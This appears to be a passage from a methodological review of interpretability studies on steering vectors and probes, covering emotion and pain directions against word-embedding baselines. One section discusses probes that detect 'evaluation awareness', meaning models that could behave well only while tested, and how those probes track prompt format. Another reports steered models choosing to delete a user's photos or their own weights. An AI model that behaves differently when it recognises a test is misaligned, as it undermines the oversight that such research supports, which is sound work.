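Barenholtz used the 709 Qwen2.5-7B stories that complied with the ban on naming the emotion, with 41 to 91 for each of the 12 emotions. The replication had generated 1,300 texts, including neutral dialogues, and discarded 493. Of the 709 stories, 188 were on the 25 test topics.

The table gives the mean AUC for distinguishing one emotion from the other eleven, and the share of test stories assigned the correct emotion out of the twelve. Uniform guessing would get 8.3% right, and always choosing the most common emotion would get 11.2%.

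| Embedding | AUC, direction from stories | AUC, direction from the name | Accuracy, direction from stories | Accuracy, direction from the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

Barenholtz built the directions from the emotion names without using any stories. Each direction is the static vector of the emotion's label minus the average of the other eleven labels' vectors, denoised in the same way. Barenholtz concludes that these directions reproduce most of the result, but how much they reproduce depends on the measure. They account for 75 to 80% of the AUC above chance, but only 54 to 62% of the accuracy above guessing.

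The story directions' remaining advantage over the label directions has two possible sources. Stories may define an emotion better than a single word can. The story directions may also score higher because one model wrote both the training and the test stories, so they can capture its writing habits, such as a stock gesture it gives to every guilty character. A direction built from the label can't capture such a habit. Scoring the same directions on another writer's stories would separate the two explanations.

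### Banning the name in human text

Stories written to avoid naming an emotion might be unusual, so Barenholtz also used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. Barenholtz then removed every comment containing any of 244 words, made up of the 27 labels, their dictionary synonyms and related forms. This removed about a quarter of the comments but lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, to between 0.78 and 0.81, so the names of the emotions contributed little to the result. However, a list built from a dictionary is unlikely to contain "lol" or "ugh", which come close to naming an emotion.

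An earlier competition also tested whether emotion can be inferred from text that doesn't name it. *IIIDYT at IEST 2018* (2018) describes how the organisers deleted words such as "sad", "angry" and their synonyms from tweets, and thirty teams entered systems to infer which of six emotions the missing word expressed. *Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018) reports the winning macro F1 of 0.71, an average across the emotions of a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. The winning system included language models, so this result doesn't show how well emotion can be inferred from vocabulary alone.

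Leaving the emotion's name out of the stories therefore doesn't show that the vector represents something more abstract than vocabulary. The same doubt applies to keyword-free vignettes such as those in *AIPsy-Affect* (2026).

### The filter as a confound

The filter can introduce a confound because its deletions left the emotions with different topics. For example, if the writing model can hardly describe a funeral without using the word "grief", the filter deletes the funeral stories from the sadness set but keeps them in the relief set. Funeral vocabulary then counts against sadness, although the original design had balanced it. The filter also selects for style, because the stories that remain are those the model wrote indirectly. An emotion with 41 remaining stories was filtered much more heavily than one with 91.

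These imbalances probably did not produce the main result. Testing on new topics limits how much a direction can gain from the mix of topics in training, although related topics may share vocabulary. Unequal numbers did not inflate the accuracy, which was slightly higher, at 44 to 54%, when Barenholtz gave each emotion equal weight. The unfiltered Reddit comments gave a similar AUC. The directions may still contain traces of the filter, which matters to anyone reusing them.

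Deleting more stories to restore the balance isn't practical. Keeping only the topics for which all 12 stories passed would probably leave none of the 100 topics, because with an average pass rate of 59%, the chance that all 12 pass is about 0.2%. Rewriting failed stories until they pass would restore the balance of topics but would still select for style. Using a more capable model to write the stories avoids most of the problem. Hollowell read 300 stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that none used its own emotion's name and 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion.

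### Whether a language model relies on the same words

Barenholtz's result means that vocabulary is enough for this kind of decoding, so a high AUC from a language model on such stories is not by itself evidence of anything beyond word associations. The language model may still use more than vocabulary, because a system that follows the plot can give the same answers as one that averages words.

Researchers met this problem earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one model on the hypothesis alone and another on both sentences. The first reached 70% accuracy and the second 91%. To test whether the full model also ignores the premise, as others had inferred from results like the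 first, they rewrote the context in 600 examples from this task and a related one so that the correct answer changed while the target sentence stayed the same. For seven of the eight kinds of change, the full model gave the new answer at least 75% of the time. For the eighth, from "neither" to "implies", it did so only 42% of the time.

Their finding may not hold for other models and tasks. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more of them and found that full models may still take the shortcut, depending on the task and the data. For emotion, the equivalent experiment would keep a story's vocabulary and change who feels what.

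A simpler step is to run both methods on the same texts. Barenholtz did this for place names, where Llama-2-7B's activations explained 88% of the variance in latitude and GloVe 47%, but reports no language-model result for the 709 stories. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) compares a language model with word counts on short descriptions of situations that people had written for ten emotions. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B chose the right emotion for 63.6% of the held-out descriptions, and a classifier based on weighted word counts did so for 54.6%. Guessing would get 10%, so the word-count classifier's gain over guessing was 83% as large as the probe's. The descriptions sometimes contain words like "scared", which help the word-count classifier, so the model's advantage might be larger on texts that avoid them.

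Hollowell used the full set of 205,200 Claude stories to compare the vectors Gemma 2 27B assigns to its input tokens, before any layer has processed them, with those from a layer two-thirds of the way up the model. The similarities among the 171 emotions at the input were close to those at the later layer, with a score of 0.88, where 1 means identical. The first component's correlation with human valence ratings rose from 0.48 at the input to 0.72 at the later layer, and the second component's correlation with arousal ratings rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Only 45 of the emotions have ratings, so 0.18 is indistinguishable from zero.

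The comparison shows that the network's layers make arousal more prominent, so a test with plain word vectors may understate how much arousal a language model's direction contains. The evidence does not establish Hollowell's stronger conclusion that arousal has to be built within the network. Arousal could lie on a later component of the input vectors, and Barenholtz cites earlier work that recovered human arousal ratings from static embeddings.

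Removing distinctive words seems a more direct way to test whether a direction depends on vocabulary. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as admitting and hiding an error, from stories with the same premise and characters. "Sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. Word counts alone separated the two sides with a median AUC of 0.986. For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with fillers such as "thing" and "place", and re-extracted the directions from Qwen3-8B. Eight of the new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the old ones, and the other two had 0.91 and 0.78.

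Scherbakov and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors capture the concepts and not only their characteristic vocabulary. But sixty words are a small part of the vocabulary that separates two sets of stories. Plain word vectors, which use only vocabulary, also performed almost as well after Barenholtz removed the comments containing any of 244 emotion words. Scoring the masked stories with word counts would show how much of the difference in vocabulary the masking removed.

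### Changed numbers and steering

Barenholtz's emotion test is a conceptual replication, not a reanalysis of the original stories. It used far fewer stories, written by a smaller model, and its averages included each story's opening. Claude's stories might be harder to classify from vocabulary. But Hollowell found that most of the arrangement of the emotions was present in the input vectors for Claude's stories, so a large difference is unlikely.

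The test is more seriously limited by scenarios in which only a number changes. In the original study, a user reports having taken some amount of Tylenol, and the emotion vectors' response changes as the dose rises. Scherbakov and colleagues repeated this with doses from 1,000 to 9,000 mg, and added a control in which the user has walked that many steps. Replacing "1,000" with "9,000" shifts a prompt's average word vector by the difference between the two numbers' vectors, divided by the number of words. The two prompts have 26 and 24 words, so their averages shift in the same direction and by almost the same amount. A direction that responds to the dose but not to the steps must therefore depend on how the number combines with the rest of the sentence.

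Scherbakov and colleagues found such directions in all three models they tested. From 1,036 vectors, they show the two in each model whose response to three drugs most exceeded their response to steps. This selection would probably produce some gap even by chance, and the single random direction they plot for comparison was not selected this way. Choosing the vectors using two drugs and testing them on the third would be more convincing.

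Word vectors also can't test steering, because a static embedding has no later computation to change. Steering can still work partly through vocabulary. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards 20 concepts, the words most characteristic of each concept rose from 1.87% of the output to 3.99% at the strongest setting. The concepts with the largest rise did not reliably get the best steering scores; the correlation was 0.36, which is within the range of chance for 20 pairs.

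The experiments with faces are better evidence, since story-derived vectors changed how models labelled photographs. But Xing and colleagues measured the effect by the probability of emotion words, and a vector that only made "fear" and related words more likely would also raise that score. They addressed part of this concern by deleting the space spanned by the six emotion vectors instead of adding one of them. The models were then much worse at recognising emotions in images than after losing a random space of the same size, so normal recognition depends on something in the space spanned by the emotion vectors.

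## The pain direction and the choice of control sentences

In the emotion studies, stories about the other emotions serve as the comparison texts. A researcher who wants a direction for a single concept has no such texts, and must decide beforehand which confounds the comparison texts should remove. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, made these decisions for pain and gave a reason for each control. They define pain as one's own present and typically aversive state. It includes grief and humiliation as well as burns, but differs from fear, anger and sadness.

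### The sentences

The core stimulus set has 200 sentences, 20 of each of ten kinds. Five kinds describe pain: physical, psychological (grief and loss), social (humiliation and exclusion), moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (lasting confusion or repeated failure). The other five are controls. "The knife slices into my finger" is an example of physical pain, and "The footsteps behind me get closer" is an example of fear, one of the controls. Tagliabue and colleagues later added four more control sets, which they used to test the direction but not to extract it.

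| Control sentences | Confound they address | Subtracted from pain |
|---|---|---|
| Fear: threat without harm | Danger | Yes |
| Negative emotion, mainly anger and disgust | Unpleasant feeling | Yes |
| Negative world state, such as taxes | Things going badly | Yes |
| Non-painful sensation, such as a weighted blanket | The body | Yes |
| Neutral statements | Whatever plain statements have in common | Yes |
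| Intense positive experiences | Arousal | No |
| Injuries described as painless | Injury | No |
| Sadness: low mood without injury | Low mood | No |
| Random everyday content | Peculiarities of the core controls | No |

The subtraction balances arousal only to the extent that the five core controls are as arousing as the pain sentences. The control sentences about fear and anger are intense, while those about blankets and passing trains are not. If pain, fear and negative emotion each had an arousal of 1 and the other three controls had 0, the controls would average 0.4, and an imbalance of 0.6 would remain.

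The core set has two versions. The template set keeps verbs and length the same across the ten kinds and changes only one or two key words, while the free set uses ordinary, varied language. Each version is written in both the first and the third person.

Tagliabue and colleagues analysed The Pile, a large public collection of text, to find out what pain is most often associated with. They disclose that Claude and GPT models helped with coding, brainstorming and analyses, but they do not state who or what wrote the stimulus sentences, so it is unclear whether a model wrote any of them. They also report no human ratings, so it is unknown whether readers find the anger sentences as unpleasant or as intense as the pain sentences.

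### Results in 25 models

Tagliabue and colleagues extracted a direction from each version in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the average of the five core controls from the average of the pain sentences and denoised the result with the main components of those controls. On held-out sentences, the free-set direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 (median 0.98), and the template-set direction with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.94. Small models did about as well as large ones. Models without assistant training also did about as well as those with it, so the models probably learn the distinction from ordinary text.

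In every model, the painless injuries scored below pain and above all the other controls. On a standardised scale, the pain sentences averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, the core controls about as far below zero, and the painless injuries between −0.4 and 0.3, depending on the model. This places the painless injuries roughly a quarter to two thirds of the way from the core controls to pain, though Tagliabue and colleagues call injury a minor confound. The painless injuries moved closer to the other controls when the researchers averaged over all tokens instead of using only the last one. They suggest that the model may not have fully processed the statement that nothing hurts by the last token.

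The researchers multiplied each direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token, to see which words the direction promotes. The free-set direction promotes "hurt", "shame", "guilt" and "worthless", along with words for pain in Dutch, French and German. The template-set direction promotes "torture", "burning" and "excruciating". The two have an average cosine of 0.61, so 63% of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Xing and colleagues found about as much disagreement between emotion vectors from different story writers, but here the same team made both sets using the same ten categories. Some of the disagreement is probably sampling noise, since each direction uses only 100 pain sentences.

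Tagliabue and colleagues mostly use the free set because it fits their broad definition of pain and depends less on a template. A researcher interested in bodily pain might have preferred the direction from the other set.

The opposite end of the free-set direction has "calm" and "relaxed" but also "fear" and "concern". Steering with a negative multiple of the direction also produced a mixture of calm and alarmed statements. Tagliabue and colleagues speculate that calm and concern are both directed outwards, at possible threats, whereas pain is directed inwards. The list of controls suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers subtracted sentences about both footsteps in the dark and warm blankets, so both enter the direction with a minus sign.

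### How pooled controls separate pain from fear

Tagliabue and colleagues originally used cosines to argue that the direction is specific to pain. The free-set direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the negative emotion direction, while those two had a cosine of 0.68 with each other. Pain therefore seemed to lie outside the cluster of unpleasant states. However, they had built the pain direction against the pooled controls, which include fear and negative emotion, and the other directions against neutral sentences alone. In a revision they rebuilt every direction against a common baseline, and the cosines changed greatly. The table gives the cosines for the free-set direction, alongside the values Barenholtz obtained from static word embeddings of the same sentences.

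| Baseline | Fear, language models | Fear, word vectors | Negative emotion, language models | Negative emotion, word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled controls for pain, neutral sentences for the rest | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Neutral sentences for all | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Pooled controls for all | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

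The effect comes from subtracting the control activations. Suppose a pain sentence has activation a + p and a fear sentence has activation a + f, where a is what they share, such as unpleasantness, and p and f are specific to each. Suppose also that the three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and that neutral sentences have activation 0. With neutral sentences as the control, the pain and fear directions are a + p and a + f. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

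Now compare pain with the average of the fear and neutral sentences, which is ½(a + f):

v = a + p − ½(a + f) = ½a + p − ½f

v · (a + f) = ½ − ½ = 0

The cosine has fallen from 0.5 to 0, although no activation has changed. The subtraction removes half of the shared part and adds a negative amount of f, which cancels the other half.

The real controls contain a smaller share of fear. Suppose that fear, negative emotion and negative world state each consist of a shared part a plus a part of their own (f, e and w), and the bodily and neutral sentences are both 0. The pain direction is then 0.4a + p − 0.2(f + e + w), and its cosine with fear is 0.125. This is close to the observed 0.12, but the match is partly luck, because real features overlap and denoising also changes the vector. Still, half of pain's squared length in this example is shared with fear, so a cosine of 0.12 is compatible with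 a large common part.

Sadness has the largest overlap with the free-set pain direction, at 0.38. Tagliabue and colleagues attribute this to the content that sadness shares with psychological pain, but sadness was also missing from the subtraction. In the example, if a sad sentence is a + s, its direction has a cosine of 0.25 with the pain direction. This is twice the value for fear, even though pain has exactly as much in common with fear as with sadness.

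Denoising probably lowers the cosines further. Three of the five kinds of control are unpleasant and two are not, so unpleasantness is likely to be one of the controls' leading components. Deleting that component would remove more of what pain shares with fear. In the five-control example, deleting the main axis along which the controls differ lowers the cosine with fear from 0.125 to 0.

As in the example of rage and terror, pooled controls help to tell pain from fear but remove part of the concept of pain, since the paper defines pain as typically aversive. Cosines computed with these controls are not evidence that a model represents pain and fear as different states, because the subtraction would have lowered the cosines anyway. With neutral sentences as the baseline, pain resembles negative emotion (0.77) at least as closely as fear does (0.68), which puts pain inside the negative-emotion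 cluster.

The held-out AUC is better evidence that the pain sentences differ from the controls. A direction can separate new pain sentences from fear and anger sentences only if the pain sentences contain something that the controls lack, though this may still be vocabulary.

### What word vectors recover

For pain, unlike emotion, Barenholtz could use the original sentences. Averaged word vectors separated pain from the core controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on the free set and 0.77 to 0.80 on the template set. An independent review had tried keyword counts and similar surface features, reached AUCs of at most 0.73 and 0.67 on the two sets, and concluded that wording did not explain the separation. The word vectors' AUCs are about halfway between those figures and the language models' results. The word vectors also reproduce the low cosines with fear and negative emotion, and their rise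 against a neutral baseline, as the table above shows.

The numb sentences, which describe painless injuries, scored between −0.07 and −0.67 in the word vectors, against about 0.7 for the pain sentences. An average of word vectors can't apply a negation to the rest of a sentence, so a low score doesn't show that a model has understood that the injury is painless. The kind of pain may also affect the comparison, because the numb sentences all describe injuries but only a fifth of the pain sentences are about physical pain. Comparing the numb sentences with the physical-pain sentences alone would remove that difference.

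Tagliabue and colleagues ran a similar test with four sets of embeddings and got similar AUCs. They also found that the free-set and template-set directions had a cosine of 0.14 to 0.30 in the word vectors, compared with 0.61 in the language models. The language models therefore capture more of what the two sets share than the average vocabulary does.

The word vectors performed worst when the controls matched pain in arousal. When Barenholtz scored held-out pain sentences against the intense positive experiences, the free-set direction reached an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 against random everyday content. At an AUC of 0.69, an intense pleasant experience outscores a pain sentence in about three out of ten random pairs. One would expect this gap if the core controls left arousal in the direction. But static embeddings also tend to give opposites similar vectors,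 because words like "joy" and "misery" occur in similar contexts. The gap may therefore partly reflect how poorly the word vectors distinguish between pleasant and unpleasant.

In all 25 language models, both pain directions separated pain from the intense positive experiences. Tagliabue and colleagues give no AUC for this comparison, so the size of the models' advantage is unknown. The result rules out a direction that represents only intensity, but not one with a substantial arousal component, because the comparison changes valence together with pain. A direction made up of pain, unpleasantness and arousal would still give a thrilling experience a low score, since the lack of pain and the pleasantness would outweigh the added intensity. Pain sentences ranging from a dull ache to agony would measure the arousal component more directly, as would intense unpleasant sentences of a kind the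 researchers had not subtracted.

The template set failed in another way. In the word vectors, its direction did not separate pain from either intense positive experiences or everyday content, with AUCs of 0.44 to 0.60. Arousal can't be the main reason, because everyday statements are calm. The template balances length and syntax, but only one or two words per sentence express the contrast, and a direction learned from so few words may not extend to other text. The AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80 within the template set did not reveal this problem because the held-out sentences followed the same template. The language models' template-set directions did separate pain from both outside sets.

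### The ending "I feel:"

Every sentence, painful or not, ends with the words "I feel:". Because the ending is always the same, it isn't a confound in the usual sense, and removing it changes none of Barenholtz's word-vector results by more than 0.01. But the researchers read the activation at the colon, where the model is about to produce a word for a feeling. The direction might therefore represent that word, such as "hurt" as opposed to "afraid", instead of the situation in the sentence. Most of the words that the free-set direction promotes could indeed complete the phrase.

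Tagliabue and colleagues also tried the sentences with no ending and with the ending "I feel" but no colon. The average activations were similar, and they chose the version with the colon because it gave the clearest separation at the last token. They then tested the direction on material that wasn't used to extract it, including 420 conversations between a user and an assistant. In all 25 models, hostility towards the assistant scored higher on the direction than a user's account of their own suffering.

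This makes it unlikely that the direction works only after that phrase. But the researchers again read the activation where the model was about to speak, so we can't tell from these conversations whether the direction represents a state or preparation for a reply. Their follow-up tests suggest that this position matters. When they swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to answer, hostility towards the next speaker still scored higher on the direction than the other speaker's suffering in all 25 models.

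### Whose pain the direction represents

The conversations also confounded who was harmed with the kind of harm. The scenarios of harm to the model consist of insults, dismissals, threats and rejected work, while the users who suffer describe grief, abuse or a broken arm. On the standardised scale, scenarios of harm to the model averaged 0.43 and those of users' suffering averaged −0.60. Users' physical pain scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories and below casual chat. As Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge, the difference could reflect only the kind of harm.

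They then rewrote 60 of the hostile scenarios so that users insulted themselves, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The average score fell by 0.45, and it fell in 24 of the 25 models. In the 41 pairs where only the target changed, the drop was 0.39. The three hostile categories they rewrote average 0.51, and users' suffering averages −0.62 in the same revised set of conversations. Changing the target therefore accounts for about 40% of the gap, and differences in content probably account for most of the rest.

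Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested three models on the same 20 insults and threats, quoted as addressed to the assistant, a coworker or the user. On the pain direction from the extraction layer, which is late in the network, harm to the assistant scored lower than the same harm to either of the others. When Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer, harm to the assistant clearly scored highest in 3 of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 15 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, mostly in the first half of the network. The test used only 20 sentences and one framing for each target, but it gives little evidence that the direction generally responds more strongly to harm aimed at the model.

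Grammatical person gives a cleaner comparison, because the two versions of a sentence differ in little besides the pronouns. In the language models, the average score of the free-set pain sentences fell from 0.84 in the first person to −0.07 in the third. It rose in two of the four sets of embeddings, barely changed in one, and fell from 0.68 to 0.29 in fastText. The language models' scores therefore depend on whose pain a sentence describes, and word associations mostly do not explain this.

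Part of that drop comes from the pronoun, which also shifts the scores of sentences without pain. Ferrara corrected for this by comparing pain sentences with controls in the same grammatical person, and found that first-person pain still scored about twice as far above its controls as third-person pain did above its own. Directions extracted separately from the two versions had cosines of 0.63 to 0.73, so much of the direction is about pain in general, but a substantial part depends on who is in pain.

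### Steering with pain, fear and sadness

Tagliabue and colleagues also compared how the directions affect a model's choices. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to stop denying that it has feelings, added a direction to its activations, and asked it to choose between two buttons whose effects they described. All the added directions had the same length. The table shows the share of trials in which the model chose the first option.

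| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

The fear direction had little more effect than a random one. Sadness had nearly as much effect as pain when the alternative to deleting the photos was doing nothing, but much less when the alternative was switching on a lamp. Ferrara repeated the choice between the photos and the lamp and again found a larger effect for pain than for sadness. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos in 80% of trials under pain and 29% under sadness, compared with 83% and 16% with it. The effect of pain therefore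 can't come entirely from what it shares with sadness and fear.

It is harder to judge how specific the effect is to pain. To compare cosines, the researchers built the fear and sadness directions against neutral sentences, but the pain direction against pooled controls. If they steered with those same directions, the experiment varied both the emotion and the baseline. A sadness direction built against fear, anger and the other controls would be a fairer comparison.

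A larger sample of random directions also gave mixed results. On four comparisons like those in the table, at most 5 of 100 random directions matched the pain direction. On five harmful buttons that also offered relief from pain, 22 of the 100 matched or exceeded it. The choices also don't show that the steered model prefers harm, because when the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts.

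The steering results also make it unclear whether "pain" is the right name for the direction. Ferrara added the direction to Llama 3.1 8B on ten neutral prompts ending in "I feel:". Words such as "guilty" and "worthless" appeared in 3, 9 and 10 of the ten completions at three increasing doses, but words for physical pain never appeared. The steered text from the 25 models in the original study was also mostly about failure and worthlessness and hardly mentioned the body. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that physical pain may matter less to a system without a body.

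The stimulus set probably contributes as well. Four of its five kinds of pain are not physical, and subtracting the control sentences about blankets and sunlight removes some of what bodily pain shares with other sensations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the template set has the same composition and its direction promotes words like "burning", yet steering with that direction also produced talk of worthlessness in most models. Steering with a direction extracted from the physical-pain sentences alone would help separate the effect of the stimulus set from that of the models.

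## Two experiments that unbalance format and topic on purpose

Pain sentences and their controls differ in several ways, so it is hard to trace an odd result to any one difference. A cleaner test varies one property of the stimulus set and holds the rest as constant as possible. Devbunova (2026) attempted this for prompt format in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, and Xenos and colleagues attempted it for prompt topic.

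Most of the earlier evidence, including the studies by Tan and colleagues and by Braun and colleagues, was indirect. For example, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reported that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the gap between positive and negative activations was not meaningfully related to how well a vector steered. Confounds could explain this result, because they widen the gap without adding any signal about the behaviour, but so could differences in how easily the behaviours change. None of this evidence established how large an imbalance has to be before it does harm.

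### Benchmark format and the probe for being tested

A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use could behave well only while someone is testing it. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect this "evaluation awareness" in a model's activations, usually by contrasting benchmark questions with messages people sent to a chatbot. Benchmark questions follow rigid templates, often with four lettered options, and chat messages rarely do, so a probe can separate the two sets by format alone.

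Devbunova varied a prompt's format separately from its context, which was either a test or ordinary use (deployment). The test prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The deployment prompts in free form were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For test prompts in free form, Devbunova used the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, the open model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems, with instructions to preserve the user's intent and not to mention a test. Devbunova left out messages that fitted none of the three benchmarks.

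Length could also have revealed which set a prompt came from, since the median was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the chat messages. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of chat messages for each bin. This gave 1,076 prompts of each kind, with nearly the same distribution of lengths.

The standard probe is a logistic regression on the last token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on the benchmark questions and the chat messages. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as evaluation at layer 24.

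| Context | Format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Free form | MuTual, first turns | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Deployment | Free form | ShareGPT, first messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe was wrong about nearly every prompt in the two combinations missing from its training. Its error rate on the rewritten requests stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% at all five layers in Devbunova's table, so choosing a different one would not have helped. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ordinary requests in a formal academic style without a template, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation, so tone was not the cause.

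A flaw in the first version of the rewrites had hidden much of this effect. DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an answer, for example after the word "Answer:", and the probe flagged only 55–70% of the rewritten requests. After Devbunova removed the leaked answers, it flagged 94–95%. This may be because the probe reads the last token, which in a prompt with a leaked answer may belong to the answer instead of the question. A researcher who had seen only the uncleaned rewrites might have underestimated the confound and concluded that the probe partly recognised ordinary requests.

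One could defend the standard probe by questioning the labels. A request written as a four-option question looks like a test, so a model could reasonably treat it as one. Whether format is a confound or part of the concept depends on what the probe is for. If it is meant to warn that a model behaves differently under test, format is a confound, because the most informative tests imitate ordinary use and have no benchmark template. The labels are also questionable for the conversational items, since the first line of a dialogue usually contains no sign that it comes from a test. The standard probe's 0% on those items may therefore not be an error.

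Models' own judgements also follow the format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had open models classify Devbunova's prompts as evaluation or deployment. The best of 32 runs reached an AUC of only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.491, down from 0.644 on a more conventional set of transcripts. It correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions but almost none of the rewritten requests. On other reworded prompts, they found that probes kept an AUC above 0.98 even where the models' answers fell below chance. They conclude that the internal representation survives, but a probe can reach 0.98 by detecting any difference that the rewording left in place.

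### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying context, because it cut false alarms on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. But the comparison favours the paired probe. Devbunova tested the standard probe on two kinds of prompt absent from its training data, but trained the paired probe on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the remaining 20%, which came from the same sources.

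Each of the four kinds of prompt has its own source or writer, so the paired probe could succeed by recognising the source or writer. Logistic regression draws a flat boundary through the activation space, which has 4,096 dimensions in this model. If the averages of the four groups do not lie in a common plane, a flat boundary can divide them into two pairs in any of the three possible ways, and it will separate the pairs almost perfectly if the groups are compact. The probe therefore doesn't need a feature for being tested, because it can use any difference that separates MuTual lines and real benchmark questions from ShareGPT messages and DeepSeek-V3's rewrites.

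The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because little in those lines suggests a test. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts, since Devbunova matched length only between the benchmark questions and the chat messages.

Another reason is that neither probe classified any of 920 harmful prompts as evaluation. The prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections used to test models. A probe for test context should flag some of these, unless the model itself represents them as real requests. In an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues, which Devbunova reviews, probes meant to detect the same concept consistently flagged safety benchmarks.

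A meaningless task could show how much the probe can achieve by recognising sources. One would train it to separate benchmark questions and chat messages from MuTual lines and rewritten requests. If the activations differed only by a format component and a context component, the four averages would form a parallelogram, and no flat boundary can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. A probe that succeeded would have to be using something else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a similar control to a different confound, the position of an activation in a chain of reasoning. The researchers gave all activations from one position the same random label, so that a control probe could succeed only by recognising positions. They reported how far the real probe's AUC exceeded the control's.

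Better stimuli would also help. DeepSeek-V3 could rewrite real benchmark questions as chat messages. The free-form test items would then contain actual tasks and have the same writer as the rewritten requests. Homework questions that students paste into chatbots are ordinary requests in benchmark format, so no model has to invent them. With several sources for each combination, a researcher could leave one source out of training and test the probe on it.

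### A topic that fills one side

Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced a confound by drawing about 90% of the examples from one topic. This nearly halved the steering score of their mean-based vector.

Such a drop is likely because steering with the skewed vector also adds the topic. If topic and concept are perpendicular, each unit of the skewed vector contains 0.85 of the topic and at most 0.53 of the concept. The skewed vector therefore needs a strength of at least 0.94 to push the model towards the concept as hard as a clean vector does at 0.5, and this adds at least 0.80 of the topic. In the paper's main experiments, a vector added at strength 1 is as long as the activation, so a strength of 0.94 would be a large disturbance. It could pull answers away from the question or garble them. The paper gives only the combined score for this test, so it is unclear which happened.

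Subtracting the topic direction corrected the skewed vector, but this requires topic labels, which researchers won't have if they haven't noticed the confound. Xenos and colleagues therefore propose a projection that needs only the concept labels. It relies on topic also varying among the texts of other concepts, where the target concept hardly varies.

For each concept c, they compute a scatter matrix S_c, which records how far its texts spread in every direction around the average of all the concepts. They then form

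A = S_target − r × (average of the other concepts' S_c)

and keep the few directions along which A is largest. The final vector is the part of the target's mean difference that lies along those directions. The weight r sets how strongly the method penalises variation in the other concepts.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the direction's cosine with an unwanted topic can depend on r. Suppose there are ten concepts, and the target's texts contain 1 unit of the target concept while all other texts contain none. One topic makes up 90% of the target's texts and 20% of the others', and its direction is perpendicular to the concept. The mean difference then has a cosine of 0.57 with the topic. If the method keeps a single direction, the cosine is 0.55 with r = 1, 0.24 with r = 10 and 0.07 with r = 30. In their main experiments, Xenos and colleagues chose r for each concept based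 on how well the vector steered, and its values on AxBench ranged from 0 to 300.

The method fails when a confound coincides with the concept. If every target text is a story and every other text is a dialogue, the projection can't separate genre from concept, and the vector's cosine with genre stays at 0.71 at all three weights. As with denoising, the method can remove a confound only if that confound varies in the other texts.

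| Vector | Natural mix of topics | About 90% from one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.565 | 0.306 |
| Mean difference without the labelled topic direction | not reported | 0.583 |
| Mean difference after projection | about 0.62 | 0.543 |

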